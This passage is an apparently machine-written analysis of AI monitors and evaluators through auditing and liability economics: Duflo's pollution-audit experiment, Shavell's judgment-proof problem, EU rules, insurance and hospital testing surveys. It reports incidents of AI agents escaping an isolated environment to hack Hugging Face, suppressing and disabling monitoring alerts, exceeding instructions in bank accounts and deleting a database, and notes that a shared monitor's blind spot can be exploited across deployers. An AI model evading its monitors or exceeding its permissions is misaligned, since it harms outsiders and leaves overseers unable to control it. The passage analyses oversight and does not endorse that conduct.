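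Selection is a problem for this study too, but it probably makes the estimate understate how much expensive auditors help. Companies with expensive auditors had to correct their interim accounts more often. Auditors don't audit those accounts, so the difference suggests that riskier companies seek out expensive auditors.

The link between price and quality held among small auditors but not within the Big Four or the next tier, where firms resembled one another more. A small company choosing between two little-known auditors can therefore learn the most from what each usually charges. However, the link weakened over the years Moon and colleagues studied, as audit quality converged but prices did not. Clients also became more likely to dismiss expensive auditors.

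### An experiment with pollution auditors

None of these studies could change who hires the auditor, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Heavily polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. The rules already limited a plant to three years with the same auditor, and auditors who cheated could lose their licence. But plants still chose and paid their auditors, and plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

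Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around two cities in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed with the existing system. For the rest, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
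- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard, often with readings just below the limit. Under the new system, such false reports were 80% less likely. Average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

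The same auditors reported more truthfully when the plant could not dismiss them and somebody checked their work. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, and the results held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. Lack of skill or equipment was therefore not the main problem, although the higher fee may have led auditors to take readings they would otherwise have made up.

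The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Random checks do little if a lenient auditor can still expect to be rehired, and randomly assigning auditors won't help much when the fee doesn't cover the work. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

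More inspections alone did not achieve the same result. A second experiment roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year per plant. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo et al., 2013), a policy report, gives preliminary results. Inspected plants received more citations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The report suggests that being caught had little effect because several further steps separated an inspection from any penalty.

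### What carries over to AI evaluators

None of these studies concerned AI, so applying them to judges and monitors is a matter of inference. DeAngelo's definition translates fairly easily. Discovery corresponds to a monitor's recall. Reporting corresponds to whether someone who is able and willing to act sees the flag:

useful oversight = recall × chance that someone independent sees the flag and acts on it

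The second factor can easily cancel out an improvement in the first. At its more sensitive setting, the stronger hypothetical monitor from the online shop flags 9.6 of the 10 harmful calls a month but also raises 4,000 false alarms. A team with 20 hours a month can read about a tenth of these alarms and will, on average, see one harmful call. At the less sensitive setting, the monitor flags only eight harmful calls, but the team sees all of them because it can read all 400 or so alarms.

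This example also shows that the definition ignores false alarms. An auditor that accused every client of fraud would discover and report every breach, but its clients would soon leave. A monitor that flagged everything would also report every breach, but people would soon stop reading its alarms.

Independence matters because a monitor reports to the deployer, whereas a financial auditor's opinion reaches investors. The shop wants to know about an unjustified refund because it loses the money, but it has less reason to want a record that its agent sent a customer's address to a stranger. If only the manager who chose the agent sees the monitor's flag, the customer may not benefit even if the monitor catches most such leaks.

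A deployer can also shop for a lenient evaluator without noticing. A team that tries five monitors and keeps the one with the fewest alarms gets a result similar to hiring a lenient auditor, even though an AI model doesn't soften its verdict to win next year's contract. Instructions can have the same effect, as with the small judge that became less accurate when Laddha and colleagues asked it to be lenient. Editing a prompt is also easier than finding a compliant auditor, as a plant in Gujarat had to do.

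The finding about fees has a parallel in AI evaluators. In Caldwell and colleagues' tests, withholding the user's request made Claude Opus 4.8 more expensive to use as a monitor and nearly useless as one. The cost rose because the case was harder, much as chaotic records add to an auditor's hours.

Finally, demand for good AI oversight probably arises for the same reason as demand for good audits. Investors can see who audited a company's accounts, but the shop's customers don't know which monitor it uses, if any, so the shop can't charge them more for a better one. It therefore has a reason to prevent its own losses, but little financial reason to prevent theirs.

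### Where the comparison breaks down

The strongest argument for large auditors doesn't apply to a model. A model has no clients to lose and no assets to seize, so it lacks the motives to look harder that DeAngelo and Dye describe. Its provider does have a reputation, and could lose many customers after a widely reported failure. But the provider usually won't learn that its model missed one bad refund in one shop, and the shop could hardly show that a different model would have caught it. The deployer has a motive of its own, though it may own too little to pay for the harm it causes.

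Access to AI evaluators is also far more equal than access to auditors. A Big Four firm can turn down a small or risky client, or charge it more, while the shop and a bank can rent the same Claude or GPT model at the same list price. The sorting of clients among auditors makes the auditing studies very hard to interpret, but it should be much weaker here. If small deployers still get worse oversight, the cause is more likely to be a lack of supporting resources, such as staff to read the alarms or labelled cases to test the model on. These have fixed costs that are much harder for a small user to cover. The closest parallel is perhaps the audit partners who did better work after moving to a Big Four firm, since they had the same skills and the same client but more support and supervision.

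Equal access also has a drawback. An auditor's blind spot affects only its own clients, but if thousands of deployers use the same monitor, they all miss the same kind of harmful action. Someone who finds a way past the monitor at one deployer can then try it at the others.

Many deployers also use an evaluator from the provider whose agent they are checking. US law restricts the other services that an auditor may sell to a company it audits, to protect the auditor's independence. An AI evaluator can be too lenient even without a motive to protect the agent, because models tend to prefer their own output and models with similar training may share mistakes. The provider does have a motive, since it profits from the agent, and it alone decides what the evaluator is trained to treat as a problem.

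An AI evaluator's work is much easier to recheck than an auditor's, because a deployer can replay a recorded tool call through a stronger model instead of sending engineers to a factory. At the list prices used earlier, repeating 20% of the shop's 100,000 monthly checks with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost 1,440 dollars, compared with 90 dollars for running Claude Haiku 5.5 on all of them. In Gujarat, a similar share of repeat checks was enough because almost a third of audits contained a false pass. Missed harmful calls are much rarer at the shop. If its monitor misses two of the 10 harmful calls each month, a random 20% sample will contain one of them about every two and a half months.

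Planting harmful calls would be quicker. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. This is hard to do with a factory's emissions, but a simulated refund request costs almost nothing to run. If a monitor's recall is 80%, testing it on fifty such requests would give an estimate with a sampling error of about six percentage points, provided the requests resemble real cases. But if the person who chose the monitor also writes the test, the shop is in effect choosing its own auditor again.

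## Who bears the loss when a weak evaluator misses something?

A deployer usually bears only part of the loss when its weak evaluator misses something. The rest falls on customers and outsiders, who had no say in choosing the evaluator. A weak evaluator can therefore be the cheapest option for the deployer even when it raises the total cost to everyone, especially if the deployer has few assets to lose. Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems tell the public, but this helps only victims who find out what happened, bring a claim and face a company that can pay.

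### Who can be hurt

The online shop's refund agent can harm four groups:

- The shop loses money when the agent refunds something a customer never bought.
- A customer loses when the agent refuses a refund that was due, or sends personal details to a stranger.
- Third parties can lose without ever dealing with the shop. A bank, for example, may have to make good a fraud that used the leaked details.
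- The provider of the agent or the monitor may lose business or face a lawsuit.

The provider often has the least at stake. Caldwell and colleagues note that in information security, the organisation that runs a model bears the consequences of its bad actions, not the laboratory that trained it. They add that when a security-testing agent goes beyond its permitted scope, a third party bears the loss.

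Who bears the loss depends on what the monitor missed. The shop pays the full amount of an unjustified refund, but the customer suffers most of the harm from a leaked address.

### When the weak monitor is the cheaper choice

A simple sum describes the deployer's choice:

deployer's cost = price of the monitor + deployer's share × (harmful events × miss rate × loss per event)

Suppose the shop faces two harmful events a year, such as leaks of many customers' details, and each causes $100,000 of harm. It can buy a weak monitor with a recall of 60% or a strong one with a recall of 85%. All the figures are invented.

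| | Weak monitor | Strong monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Price per year | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected misses per year | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Expected loss per year | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Total cost to society | $82,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost to a deployer that bears 30% of losses | $26,000 | $29,000 |

The strong monitor costs $18,000 more and prevents $50,000 of expected losses, so it is better for society. But a deployer that bears 30% of losses saves $3,000 a year by using the weak one and leaves everyone else $35,000 worse off. It would choose the strong monitor only if it bore more than 36% of losses (18,000 ÷ 50,000).

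The switching point falls as a deployer grows, because part of the strong monitor's cost is fixed. With 20 harmful events a year and the same prices, the strong monitor would prevent $500,000 of losses, and the switching point would be 3.6%. If the prices also rose tenfold, it would stay at 36%. Most deployers are between these two cases, because token charges rise with the number of checks but the cost of validation hardly does.

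This calculation leaves out false alarms, which can matter as much as the price. If the strong monitor raised fewer false alarms and so saved $10,000 of staff time, its extra cost would fall to $8,000 and a share of 16% would be enough.

For harm to outsiders, the deployer's share is roughly a product of four factors:

share = chance that the victim finds out × chance that the victim then claims × chance that the claim succeeds × fraction of the award that the deployer can pay

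If half the victims find out, half of those file claims, and 80% of claims succeed, a deployer that can pay in full still bears only 20% of the loss. Even a rich firm would then be better off with the weak monitor, unless fines or lost sales raised its share.

### Firms that can't pay

A firm's size matters most in determining what fraction of a loss it can pay. Economists call a party *judgment-proof* if its assets are smaller than the loss it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) describes an injurer with $30,000 in assets facing a $100,000 liability. Like the poorer auditor in Dye's argument, the injurer can't lose more than it owns, so it treats the accident exactly like one with a $30,000 liability. Its share of the loss is 30%, the same as the deployer's in the table.

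Suppose care costs x and reduces the probability p(x) of an accident that causes a loss L. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x) × L. An injurer that is indifferent to risk and has assets y smaller than L minimises x + p(x) × y, so it takes too little care. Shavell shows that if the injurer has to pay for any accident it causes, it takes no care when its assets are very small, and more care as they grow.

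With two harmful events a year, a shop with $30,000 in assets bears even less than 30% of the loss, because its creditors can take those assets only once. If misses are independent, the weak monitor misses at least one of the two events 64% of the time, and the strong monitor does so 28% of the time. The strong monitor would reduce the shop's expected penalty by about $10,900 but cost $18,000 more. The shop would need about $50,000 in assets for the strong monitor to be worth buying.

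A judgment-proof firm is also too willing to use a risky system at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Suppose the shop's agent saves it $40,000 a year in wages. Monitoring and losses cost society $50,000 a year even with the strong monitor, so the shop should not use the agent. But if the shop bears only 30% of losses, its own costs are $26,000, and it uses the agent anyway.

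Large firms have more to lose. A retailer worth $50 million could pay for both events in full, and newspapers are more likely to report its mistakes than a corner shop's. If its victims find out and claim compensation, the retailer should buy the strong monitor on financial grounds alone.

Whether a firm is judgment-proof depends on its assets relative to the harm it can do. Shavell notes that a drug with bad side effects could exhaust the assets of even a large enterprise, and a large firm can also put a risky activity into a subsidiary that owns very little. A small shop whose agent can only issue refunds of up to $50 may not be judgment-proof. Limiting what the agent can do may protect outsiders better than a stronger monitor would.

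### Strict liability and negligence

The table assumes *strict liability*, under which a deployer pays for the harm its agent causes however careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court decides that reasonable care means using the strong monitor, a deployer that buys it pays $20,000 and owes victims nothing. A deployer that bears 30% of losses still expects to pay $26,000 with the weak monitor, so it now prefers the strong one, and the switching point falls from 36% to 22.5% (18,000 ÷ 80,000).

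Shavell reaches the same general conclusion. An injurer who takes proper care escapes liability entirely under negligence but only becomes less likely to be liable under strict liability, so negligence gives a firm with few assets a stronger incentive to take care. But negligence leaves the victims of a careful deployer with no compensation. They would bear the remaining $30,000 of expected losses a year, and the deployer would use its agent whenever the agent was worth more than $20,000 to it.

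*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later reply to Shavell, argues that the ranking of strict liability and negligence depends on whether care takes effort, as Shavell assumed, or money. When care takes money, as a monitor does, the reply finds that strict liability leads to more care. This may be because a firm near bankruptcy pays for a monitor partly with money that victims could otherwise have claimed. Even after this correction, negligence gives the shop the stronger incentive when it has only two monitors to choose from, but by a smaller margin.

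### When one deployer's monitor endangers others

Some harms depend on how careful several deployers are. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares such cases to the defence of a city. If the strength of the city's wall depends on all the builders' combined work, safety depends on total effort. If attackers can get in where the wall is lowest, safety depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best shot.

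In Varian's model, each party chooses its effort to maximise its own payoff:

payoff = chance that the system works × value to this party − cost per unit of effort × effort

Each party ignores the value of a working system to the others. When reliability depends on everyone's total effort, the party with the highest ratio of value to cost does all the work and the others free ride, so too little gets done. In a weakest-link system, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, because nobody gains by making more effort than that party. Adding parties with varying costs tends to make a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable.

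Fraud checks on a card payment are closer to total effort, because the shop's monitor, the card company and the bank each have a chance to stop a bad payment. A shop that expects the bank to catch most fraud may spend little on its own monitor, and this can be reasonable as long as the bank does catch it. But the bank can't see whether the shop's agent has sent a customer's address to the wrong person, so its checks don't help there.

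A weak monitor puts other deployers at risk when the agent it monitors can affect something they share. For example, a coding agent might publish a software component that hundreds of firms install, or a hotel's booking agent might have access to a reservation system that also holds other hotels' guest records. A mistaken refund, by contrast, doesn't affect other deployers.

Suppose five firms share a login system, and each has a 2% chance a year of an agent mistake that lets intruders in. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 10%. If one firm switches to a weak monitor and its own risk rises to 20%, that chance rises to 26%. Even if the other four firms halved their own risks, it would fall only to 23%, so they would do better to help pay for a stronger monitor at the fifth firm.

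When attacks are deliberate, the attacker also responds to costs. In Varian's version with an attacker, the attacker gives up if the defender's cost of effort, relative to what it has at stake, is lower than the attacker's. Otherwise the attacker keeps up the pressure and the defender has to make its maximum effort. A small deployer with little to lose is less likely to make an attacker give up, and AI agents make attacks cheaper. Hong (2026), in *'You don't want rogue agents'*, a *Fortune* article, cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Much of the loss from stolen card records falls on cardholders and banks, not on the firm that failed to protect the records.

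The best liability rule also differs between total-effort and weakest-link systems. For total effort, Varian proposes that the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply should pay the costs that a failure imposes on the others. For a weakest-link system, he finds that strict liability isn't enough in general and a negligence rule is needed. A firm that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful, but a weakest-link system fails unless every firm is careful. Under a negligence rule, each firm has to meet the standard of care to avoid paying.

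### What counts as reasonable care

A court applying negligence law must decide how good a monitor should have been. In a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Under that test, a deployer that refuses to spend $18,000 to prevent $50,000 of expected losses is negligent, even if most of those losses would have fallen on other people.

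Few courts could do this calculation for a real monitor, because it requires the recall of both monitors on the deployer's own traffic, which a small deployer has usually not measured. A court might instead look at what other firms in the trade do, and if most use a cheap, untested monitor, doing the same could look reasonable. A deployer may even fear that testing its monitor would create evidence against it, because a victim's lawyer could use a report that shows a 40% miss rate.

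Courts have found it easier to decide who bears the loss when the AI system's mistake was visible. *Courts to Companies* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, describes a 2024 case in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy and refused to pay. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

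The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal did not consider whether a second model should have checked the chatbot's answers. Few people would spend hours on a claim for that amount, so a deployer's share of the losses can be low even when the law favours the victim.

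A German court reached a similar result in June 2026. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for search summaries that falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the court's view that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google was both provider and deployer, so the ruling doesn't show how a court would divide a loss between the shop and the company that built its agent.

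Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, just as it would treat a human writer hired by the deployer. This matches one of Shavell's remedies for the judgment-proof problem: extending liability to another party that has assets and can control the injurer. An employer can pay for harm that an employee could not, but an AI deployer may lack the assets to do so. The same reasoning would favour extending liability to the provider, but the provider doesn't choose the deployer's monitor or read its alarms.

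Victims have a harder time when they can't see what an agent did. *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* (Webber and Newkirk, 2026) warns that AI errors are often hard to detect without independent verification. A customer who gets a false answer about a discount has a record of it in the chat, but one whose address the agent sent to a stranger may never learn how the stranger got it. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) calls the question in its title "wide open".

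### European rules

The EU's AI Act puts several duties directly on deployers, but its human oversight and monitoring duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring or credit decisions. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an official summary of the duties, says deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, provide competent human oversight and monitor how the system operates. They must also keep logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents to providers and authorities. The shop's refund agent probably does not count as high-risk.

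Article 26, reproduced on activemind.legal, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. It also lets deployers decide how to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. It doesn't require an AI monitor or set a minimum recall for one, so two deployers with very different miss rates could both comply. The duty to keep logs may help victims most, because unrecorded actions are hard to prove.

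These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

The revised Product Liability Directive applies sooner, from 9 December 2026, and imposes strict liability, so victims don't have to prove fault. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, and treats a company that develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand as the manufacturer. The manufacturer has to pay if a defect in the agent causes physical injury, psychological harm or the destruction of non-professional data, but the directive doesn't cover lost money. The manufacturer can't use a contract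 clause to avoid the victim's claim.

The shop is probably not a manufacturer, because it only uses a rented agent to serve its customers. Even if it were, a refused refund is only a financial loss. A small firm that sells an AI fitness coach under its own name is in a different position. If the coach recommends sprints to a user with a heart condition and the firm's monitor doesn't stop it, the firm may have to pay for the injury, however carefully it chose the monitor. If the claim is larger than the firm's assets, the injured user bears the rest of the loss.

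Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that this directive matters more than the AI Act to small businesses that build software. A manufacturer can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software. A firm that neglects its monitor after the sale could therefore be liable for a failure years later.

The directive generally binds companies through national laws, so its start date is not certain. Austria's government had not put a bill to parliament by 4 December 2026, five days before the deadline. Victims and deployers elsewhere would need to check whether their own country has passed its law.

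The EU also dropped a proposed law that might have helped with financial losses, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. It would have made fault easier to prove, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, and that the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed one of the Socialists, Brando Benifei, about the gaps the withdrawal left and how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that build and use an AI system. Someone who loses money because an evaluator missed an error still depends mainly on national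 law and on whatever evidence the deployer kept.

### Contracts

Contracts can shift a loss between the deployer and the provider, but they usually can't remove the claims of people who never signed them. Business software suppliers commonly cap their liability at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. If the shop's provider uses such a cap, the shop can also recover less if it chose a cheap monitor. At the list prices used earlier, the cap would be about $1,080 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and $86,400 for Claude Fable 5.2.

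Even a high cap helps only if the shop has a valid claim. If the provider never promised a particular recall, a miss by the monitor does not clearly breach the contract. Suppliers often give customers an *indemnity*, a promise to cover certain legal claims against the customer. For AI services this typically concerns copyright, so it would not help with a leaked address or a bad refund. A bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap or a wider indemnity, but a small shop normally has to accept the standard terms.

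Businesses also try to leave losses with their customers. ActuIA reports that on 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they will bear any losses that result from giving their login details to an AI agent. These customers can't choose or even see the monitor that the agent's provider uses. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some outside agents had reached accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, although Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, describes consumers' legal protection against such mistakes as murky.

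### Insurance

Insurance could compensate victims whom a small deployer can't pay, but such a deployer has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, if an injurer with $30,000 in assets buys coverage for the full $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium pays for losses it would never have borne, so it may rationally buy less coverage or none.

For deployers that do buy insurance, the choice of monitor depends on whether the insurer can check which one they use. At a fair price, full cover for the two harmful events costs $80,000 a year with the weak monitor and $30,000 with the strong one. If the insurer checks and sets the premium accordingly, the strong monitor is $32,000 cheaper overall, and the deployer buys it. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, so the deployer saves $18,000 by picking the weak monitor. The insurer will expect this and charge the weak monitor's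 premium.

Shavell expects insurers to reward precautions such as safety devices more than good staff training, because they can verify the devices cheaply. An insurer could confirm from invoices that the shop pays for a particular model, but it would have more trouble finding out whether the shop has set a sensible threshold, shows the monitor the customer's request and has someone read the alarms. These choices affect recall as much as the model does, so a discount for using an expensive model could go to a shop that has set up its monitor badly.

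Some insurers are also withdrawing cover. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a deployer's ordinary liability policy may not cover its agent. Dedicated policies do exist. One, launched in 2025 by the start-up Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London, pays when an AI system performs worse than in an initial assessment. Such a policy requires someone to measure the system first, which most small deployers have not done. PYMNTS's *AI CEOs Could Be Held Liable For Rogue Model Actions* (2026) reports that insurers expect multimillion-dollar claims over "rogue" agents, so cover will probably not get cheaper.

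A government could make insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. Compulsory insurance can also keep out firms with few assets. A shop that can't afford $50,000 a year for the strong monitor and full cover would have to give up its agent. That would be the right result if the agent saved the shop $40,000 a year, but not if it saved $60,000 and the shop couldn't raise the money.

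### Incidents and the case closest to monitoring

The first loss from an agent's mistake often falls on whoever owns the damaged system. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes how the AI coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. The company that had deployed the agent suffered first. A monitor that reviewed the record afterwards could have explained the loss but not prevented it, because the deletion took less time than a person needs to read an alarm.

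In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) puts the alleged scale at 700 agents and 17,600 actions over two and a half days, and points out that the hacked company pays for the cleanup. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI monitored its agents.

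California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November. He accuses the company of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). He also cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

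Neither the Air Canada nor the Munich decision depended on whether an AI judge or monitor was good enough. The California case comes closest to a dispute about an evaluator's quality, but no court has ruled on it yet. It also concerns one of the richest AI companies, so it may offer little guidance on what a court would expect of a shop with $30,000 in assets.

Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make the company give up profits from the practices in question, and impose civil penalties. The penalties would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face, but they would still increase the share of the loss that OpenAI bears and give it more financial reason to improve its monitoring.

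## How is oversight distributed among deployers today?

Surveys show that organisations with more money and support test their AI systems more, but the surveys described here don't record which model, if any, does the checking. For example, the American Hospital Association (2026) asks US hospitals what share of their AI tools they have evaluated on their own patients' data and who is accountable for those evaluations. It doesn't ask how they tested the tools or whether a second AI model helped, so the answers can't show whether small hospitals use cheaper AI judges than large ones.

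Testing is still a useful proxy because testing an AI tool requires much the same resources as validating an evaluator, namely labelled cases from the deployer's own work and someone who knows how to use them. Differences between deployers are large among US hospitals and smaller among businesses. Providers have also begun to reduce these differences by building monitors into their products.

### Which hospitals test their AI

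The best figures concern hospitals' use of *predictive AI*, which estimates risks such as a patient developing sepsis or being readmitted. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a 2025 study by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs*, which used a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had higher profit margins, belonged to a multi-hospital system, or built their own models.

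These percentages probably count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, analysed the same 2023 survey and found 63% and 44% when it counted hospitals this way. Including hospitals that tested only some or a few models raised the figures to 80% and 73%.

The table shows ONC's results for 2024. The last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI. ONC doesn't define those columns, but they average out to its national figures for testing most or all models, which were 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias.

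| Hospitals | Use predictive AI | Test for accuracy | Test for bias | Evaluate or monitor after installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Customers of the largest records-software vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
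| Customers of other vendors | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Whether a hospital tests for accuracy is much more closely tied to system membership than to size. Large hospitals are nine percentage points more likely than small ones to test, while system members are 35 points more likely than independent hospitals. A small hospital in a large system can presumably use the system's specialists and spread the cost of a test over every hospital that runs the same model.

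From 2023 to 2024, system members improved from 66% to 76% while independent hospitals slipped from 44% to 41%, which widened the gap between them from 22 points to 35. Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, so their small decline may be noise, but the gap is too large to be explained that way.

Patients' exposure to untested AI looks more equal, because independent hospitals use less AI. Multiplying the columns gives about 22% of independent hospitals that use predictive AI without reporting that they tested most of it for accuracy (0.37 × 0.59), compared with 21% of system members (0.86 × 0.24). Independent hospitals are therefore more likely to go without the tools, and whatever benefits they bring, than to run untested ones. This could change quickly if they adopt AI faster than they learn to test it.

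Nong's team worried about hospitals that buy ready-made models and don't test them. Nong pointed out that developers may have designed these models for patients very different from a rural hospital's. Customers of the largest records vendor test much more than other vendors' customers, perhaps because that vendor makes testing easier or because its customers have more money.

### Generative AI arrives before the test results

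The same surveys show generative AI, such as software that drafts doctors' notes, spreading faster than predictive AI did. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses the 2024 survey to compare hospitals' experience testing predictive AI with their plans for generative AI. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 47% did all three kinds of checking in the table for most or all of their models, and 33% did none.

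Among hospitals that did no such checking, 28% already had generative AI built into their records software. The rate was highest, at 61%, among hospitals that did only one kind of checking. Among those that did all three kinds, 40% already had it and another 40% planned to add it within a year.

A follow-up study, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), found that 61% of hospitals had generative AI built into their records software in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, and 77% used it in some form. After controlling for other characteristics, the study found that hospitals in a health system were 16 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use generative AI. The gap for predictive AI was 24 points. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were not statistically significantly less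 likely than other hospitals to use generative AI.

Poorer hospitals may therefore be catching up in use, but the follow-up doesn't cover testing. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asked what share of generative AI tools each hospital had tested for accuracy and bias, but Richwine and colleagues report only adoption, uses and suppliers. The 2026 form adds AI agents that complete tasks by themselves, such as scheduling, so its results could show who uses them but not who monitors them.

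All of these figures are self-reported, and only about half of the hospitals answered. A hospital that compared 30 predictions with patient records and one that checked 30,000 could both report that they had tested a model.

Budgets show a similar pattern. The Advisory Board (2025), a healthcare research company, reports that Black Book Research surveyed 182 hospital leaders in late 2025. Large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance and safety, compared with 2.3% at small hospitals. At those rates, a large system with ten times the budget of a small hospital would spend about 30 times as much. This is a small commercial survey, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but spending less would make it hard for small hospitals to pay the fixed costs of testing.

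### Businesses of different sizes

Surveys of businesses mostly measure AI use and written policies. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covered 4,450 businesses. Among those that handled digital data, 21% of large businesses used AI for customer-service chatbots, compared with 4% of sole traders and 4% of firms with up to nine employees. A small shop with an AI refund agent would therefore be unusual in Britain.

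In the same survey, 56% of large businesses had a formal written AI policy, and smaller businesses were less likely to have one. About 17% of all businesses using AI had no policy at all. These figures are weak evidence about oversight, because a sole trader has no staff to write a policy for, and a large company can have a policy that nobody follows.

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), which Australia's National AI Centre sponsored, comes closer to measuring oversight. The research firm asked decision-makers at 418 organisations which of 45 practices they had adopted. Organisations with 20 to 99 employees had adopted 13 on average, and those with 1,000 or more had adopted 16. On an index from 0 to 100 that also gives credit for planned practices, the two groups scored 40 and 47.

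Testing was uncommon among organizations of any size. Across the sample, 34% tested their models regularly and 33% had a robust process for ongoing monitoring. The least common practice, at 21%, was assessing a vendor's performance claims when planning to use a model whose workings the organization couldn't inspect. This is the practice most like testing a rented judge or monitor, and only half of the top-scoring group had done it.

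The difference between 13 and 16 practices may understate the gap in oversight, because it doesn't reflect how well organisations carry out those practices. The survey also excludes businesses with fewer than 20 employees, where the gap is likely to be widest.

Trinity College Dublin's *AI Economy Report 2026* (2026) concludes that large organisations in Ireland are no further ahead than smaller ones in AI policy or governance, and that most Irish organisations report minimal oversight. The report is inconsistent about AI use, which it describes as "broadly similar" across sizes in one place and significantly higher at large organisations in another. Overall, the business surveys suggest that a company with a large budget may still do very little oversight.

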